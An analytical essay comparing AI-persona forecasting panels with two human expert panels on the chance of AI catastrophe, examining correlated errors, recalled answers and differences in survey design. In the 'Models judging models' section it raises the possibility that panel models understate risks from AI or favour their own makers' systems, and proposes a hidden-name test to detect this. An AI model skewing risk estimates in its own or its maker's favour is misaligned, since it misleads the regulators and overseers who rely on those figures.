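Staff at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI was probably still worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They are testing this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with an epidemic. Forecasts about AI itself have a worse record. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions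 in mathematics, but it has since solved one.

### Five personas, one set of errors

Averaging experts helps because their errors partly cancel, and errors that come from one model won't. Suppose that n experts make errors of the same typical size, and that any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

> n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. With an invented correlation of 0.3, five people are worth about 2.3 independent ones. With 0.9, five personas are worth 1.09, and fifty are worth 1.11.

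The true correlation between personas is unknown, but the evidence suggests that it is high. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points and the second fell only to 4.4. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware pilot with five identical superforecasters, the estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points. Similarly, the institute's staff said that an AI asked to adopt the view that progress will be very fast gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what the view implies.

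Human experts share errors too, as when most of a panel relies on the same review article, but an organiser can recruit another person who has run her own trial. Mixing language models is a better way to address their shared errors. The best forecasting systems already combine models from different firms, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Lorenz and Fritz recommend disagreement between models, along with the first-round spread, as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. AIRO uses four models, but they come from only two companies. Different companies' models also learn from much of the same public text, so mixing them reduces the problem by an unknown amount.

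### Recalled answers

A model might also do well by remembering published results. Lorenz and Fritz checked this for Cybench, the only one of the three tests that existed before both models' training data ended. When asked to state each system's score from memory, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, about three to four times their errors in the real exercise. In that exercise, their errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, on scores that appeared after their training data ended. Memory of exact scores therefore explains little of the models' accuracy.

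Remembered opinions are harder to rule out than remembered answers. A target question has no known answer for a model to recall, but its training data probably include much of what specialists have written about the question. A simulated panel that agrees with a human one therefore provides little independent confirmation. The ice-sheet comparison is mildly reassuring, since models that had simply memorised the published study would not have produced half its figure.

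### Models judging models

The language models on these panels are estimating the danger from systems like themselves, and the companies that trained them have an interest in the results. AIRO's panel included GPT-6 Astra nine days after OpenAI classed the model as Critical in cybersecurity. Training might lead a model to understate the risks of AI, or to overstate them, since the text it learns from is full of warnings about AI.

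AIRO's estimates don't appear biased in AI's favour. Astra gave the highest of the four, and the median is three times the human experts' figure for 2050. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what an unbiased model would say, and 6% could still be too low. An organiser could adapt the method of hiding names to test whether panellists favour their own company's models. They would ask a panellist about a model from its own company, then about the same model under a rival's name, and compare the answers. This test wouldn't detect a bias about AI in general. Ordinary seed questions would miss that bias too, just as they miss an employee who distorts only the estimate that matters.

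The people who run the panel may be a bigger worry. A company that classifies its own product this way chooses the base model, the personas, the evidence and the wording. In the ransomware scenario, changing the base model alone changed the estimated number of attacks almost twentyfold. At $11 a run, the company could try fifty versions in a day and publish the one with the lowest risk estimate. An organiser should register the set-up before the first run, use models from several companies, and publish every run, including the discarded ones.

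## Why two expert panels disagree about AI catastrophe

On similar questions, AIRO's language models and LEAP's human experts differed threefold on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Two panels of human experts, questioned within nine months of each other, seem to disagree far more. In a Delphi study by the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with the highest, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. LEAP's median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, about 70 times lower than the Delphi study's highest figure.

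A regulator with a 5% cutoff would choose a strict risk class based on the Delphi figure and a lenient one based on LEAP's. The two studies differed in almost every part of their design, but their published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much most of the differences matter.

### How the panels worked

To find people who work on harms from AI, the Delphi organisers emailed people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached their own professional networks and opened a public form where experts could volunteer. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 163 of the 826 people invited from the database or through a colleague's nomination took part, which leaves about 109 who came through the form or the networks.

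Each expert picked the risks she knew about from the list of 24, so 163 people rated the risk from AI that nobody can interpret and only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, she divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. She did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" precautions that are worth their cost.

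LEAP began with lists of people policymakers would be likely to consult, namely much-cited AI scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The lists grew to 4,013 people, 280 (7%) of whom completed at least one of the first three surveys, and recommendations from panellists helped bring the total to 339. The experts answer five or six questions a month. For the catastrophe question, each gave the probability of a single event by several dates.

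| | Delphi study | LEAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | September to November 2025 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 for the catastrophe questions |
| Rounds | Three, with everyone's answers and anonymous comments in between | One answer per survey |
| Dropout | 58 of 272 did not finish all three rounds | 23% fewer experts in the second survey than the first, then 4% fewer in the third |
| Pooling | Mean | Median, weighted to match the original lists |
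| Reward | No payment described, though many panellists are co-authors | $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy and for good reasoning |

LEAP's accuracy prizes use proper scoring rules, so honest answers pay best. But a prize that depends on what happens by 2050 is a weak incentive, so the Forecasting Research Institute has sometimes made distant questions easier to score by asking panellists to predict what the panel will think later. One early question asked what share of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The institute reported the answers as the chance of each kind of progress. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread the question. The institute corrected its description but held that the main findings stood.

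### What counts as a catastrophe

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. The Delphi's "catastrophic" level starts at one million deaths, but an event can also qualify without any deaths if it causes a loss of $100 billion, power cuts across several countries, a worldwide loss of privacy, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

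LEAP also asked its experts about a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Their median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62%. They gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, though the product of two medians is only a rough guide to what the panel thinks. This estimate is about 50 times LEAP's 0.3% and falls within the Delphi's range of 12.8% to 21.5% for its five most severe risks.

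The definition therefore explains most of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the Delphi's million. LEAP's experts would have given less than 15% for a million deaths, but how much less is unknown.

The Delphi's financial threshold is also lower than it looks, because it covers harm that can build up over five years, whereas LEAP asked about an event. The organisers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. One panellist, commenting on discrimination by AI, doubted that precautions could keep losses under $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. An expert who blames AI for most fraud by 2030 could therefore call the result catastrophic without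 expecting anything that most people would call a catastrophe.

The Delphi researchers consider their figures broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. By that standard, estimates of 2% and 20% are consistent, though they would often put a technology in different risk classes.

### What AI must have caused

LEAP's question requires AI to be the direct cause. The Delphi's list includes competitive dynamics (companies or states racing each other), governance failure and rising inequality, which make other harms more likely. The Delphi's form didn't specify how much of a harm had to be caused by AI. One panellist asked whether the ratings meant absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function. Those patients may die waiting for a transplant, but some would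 have missed out on one under the older test too.

LEAP's experts gave a 4.2% chance of a very large catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and a 2% chance of one caused by AI. Even attributing every such catastrophe to AI would only about double LEAP's estimate for AI.

For smaller harms the effect could be much larger, because AI will play some part in so many events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's panellists disagreed about this. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were still substantial.

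### Five levels and 100 points

The form may have raised the Delphi's figures. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed categories tend towards giving each one an equal share. An equal share here is 20%, close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. An expert who thought the probability was 0.3% would also find it awkward to express that when dividing 100 points.

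How much could this matter? Suppose each answer is a blend of what the expert believes and an equal split, with the same blend for every risk. An expert who thought catastrophe impossible would then report 20% multiplied by the weight on the equal split. Assuming pragmatic precautions, the panel gave competitive dynamics a chance of about 7%, so that weight can't be above 7/20, or 35%. Removing a pull of that size gives these figures:

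| Risk, without extra precautions | Reported | Largest pull removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% |

A pull towards 20% hardly changes the top figure, which is already close to 20%. The lower figures are more doubtful. The researchers stress that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, but a panel that thought catastrophe impossible would report 5% if a quarter of the weight went to the equal split. This blend is a crude model, and the pull surely varies from person to person. Still, the form could have produced the result about all 24 risks more easily than any other.

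### Means and medians

The Delphi reports the mean of the experts' answers and LEAP reports the median, so they could publish very different figures from the same answers. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 5% and 30%, the mean is 7.1% and the median is 0.3%.

The real answers probably have this lopsided shape, since the Delphi researchers found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level. The researchers had a good reason to use means, because the medians of five shares need not add up to 100%. Murphy and colleagues also switch to means when the answers must sum to 100%, so LEAP would have used the mean for the Delphi's question. The Delphi team has published its data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

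### Who was on the panels

The Delphi panel consists of people who chose to work on the dangers of AI, and some also volunteered for the study. The researchers accept that such people may be more worried than other experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, reports that its sample may have the same bias, because people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

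LEAP had some of this too. About 28% of its first respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14% of those on the original lists. Giving these respondents less weight did not meaningfully change the results of the first three surveys, but those surveys asked about things like electricity use and test scores. Affiliation may matter much more for a question about mass death.

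The choice of people can affect the estimate considerably. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and superforecasters put it at 2.1%, a sixfold gap, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The gap is much larger when people are picked for their opinions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

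The Delphi organisers chose people by their field of work, which suggests an effect nearer to six than to 170, though the volunteers could raise it. The panels may also have expected AI to advance at different speeds, but this can explain only a little of the gap, because LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at just 1% even when the institute told them to assume rapid progress.

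### Why the risks don't add up to a total

The chances of catastrophe from the Delphi's five most severe risks sum to 90%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63% if the risks were independent and 21.5% if they all described the same disaster. The panel never estimated this overall chance, and GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures.

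The risk areas overlap heavily. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the result could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and perhaps under governance failure. If many areas share the same few scenarios, the number of areas adds little to the worry, though Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, called it "incredibly worrisome" that experts saw a 10% chance in so many of them.

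LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 is included in its 2% by 2050, which is included in its 4.2% for catastrophes from any cause.

### A test for both panels

Neither study weighted its experts by their answers to seed questions, and no question went to both panels. A joint test could start with a target question that has one kind of harm and one threshold:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will any event kill more than 1 million people within a year of its start, if it would not have killed that many without the actions or advice of an AI system?

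An organiser would divide each panel at random into three groups. The first would give a single probability. The second would spread 100 points over five ranges of deaths, the highest being "more than 1 million". The third would do the same, but with the highest range split at 100 million. If the two parts of the split range together got more points than the unsplit range, splitting would be inflating the answers. If the Delphi panel still gave much higher figures than LEAP's when both gave a single probability, the difference would come from who was on each panel. Since 214 experts finished the Delphi, each of its groups would have about 70, which should be enough to detect a tenfold difference but not a small one.

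Everyone would also answer seed questions. A good one would be the FBI's total for cybercrime losses in 2026, because it will be known within months and LEAP's experts have already forecast $25 billion if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Answers to these questions can reveal which experts are overconfident, but not who is right about a catastrophe. The organiser should publish each group's mean and median, then bring together the most and least worried experts from both panels to look for evidence that would change their minds.

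### What survives the comparison

The count of 18 risks above 10% could easily change. For false information, the average has a 95% interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, and the researchers warn that small changes in how the levels are worded could move a risk across the 10% line. They also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and Thompson makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. But safety limits in those fields mostly concern deaths and accidents, while the Delphi's catastrophes include financial losses and the erosion of privacy.

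The ranking is more reliable, because every risk had the same form and the same definitions. The order within the top five is not meaningful, since their average severities run only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. But all 272 experts, whatever their specialism, also named the three risks that worried them most. Three of the top five for severity were among the five named most often: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities. LEAP's panellists, asked what would cause a smaller AI disaster, most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both panels therefore put cyberattacks near the top, which is useful to anyone deciding where to spend money on defence.

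Both panels also expect precautions or slower progress to reduce risk. The Delphi panel lowered its severity estimate for every risk in the pragmatic precautions scenario, though that name encourages lower estimates. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

LEAP's 0.3% chance that 800 million people die is an expected loss of 2.4 million lives, while the Delphi's 21.5% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 215,000. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the Delphi's catastrophes could be much larger than that minimum of a million deaths, and many would involve no deaths. But a regulator who chose a lenient class because of LEAP's 0.3% would be ignoring the size of the event.
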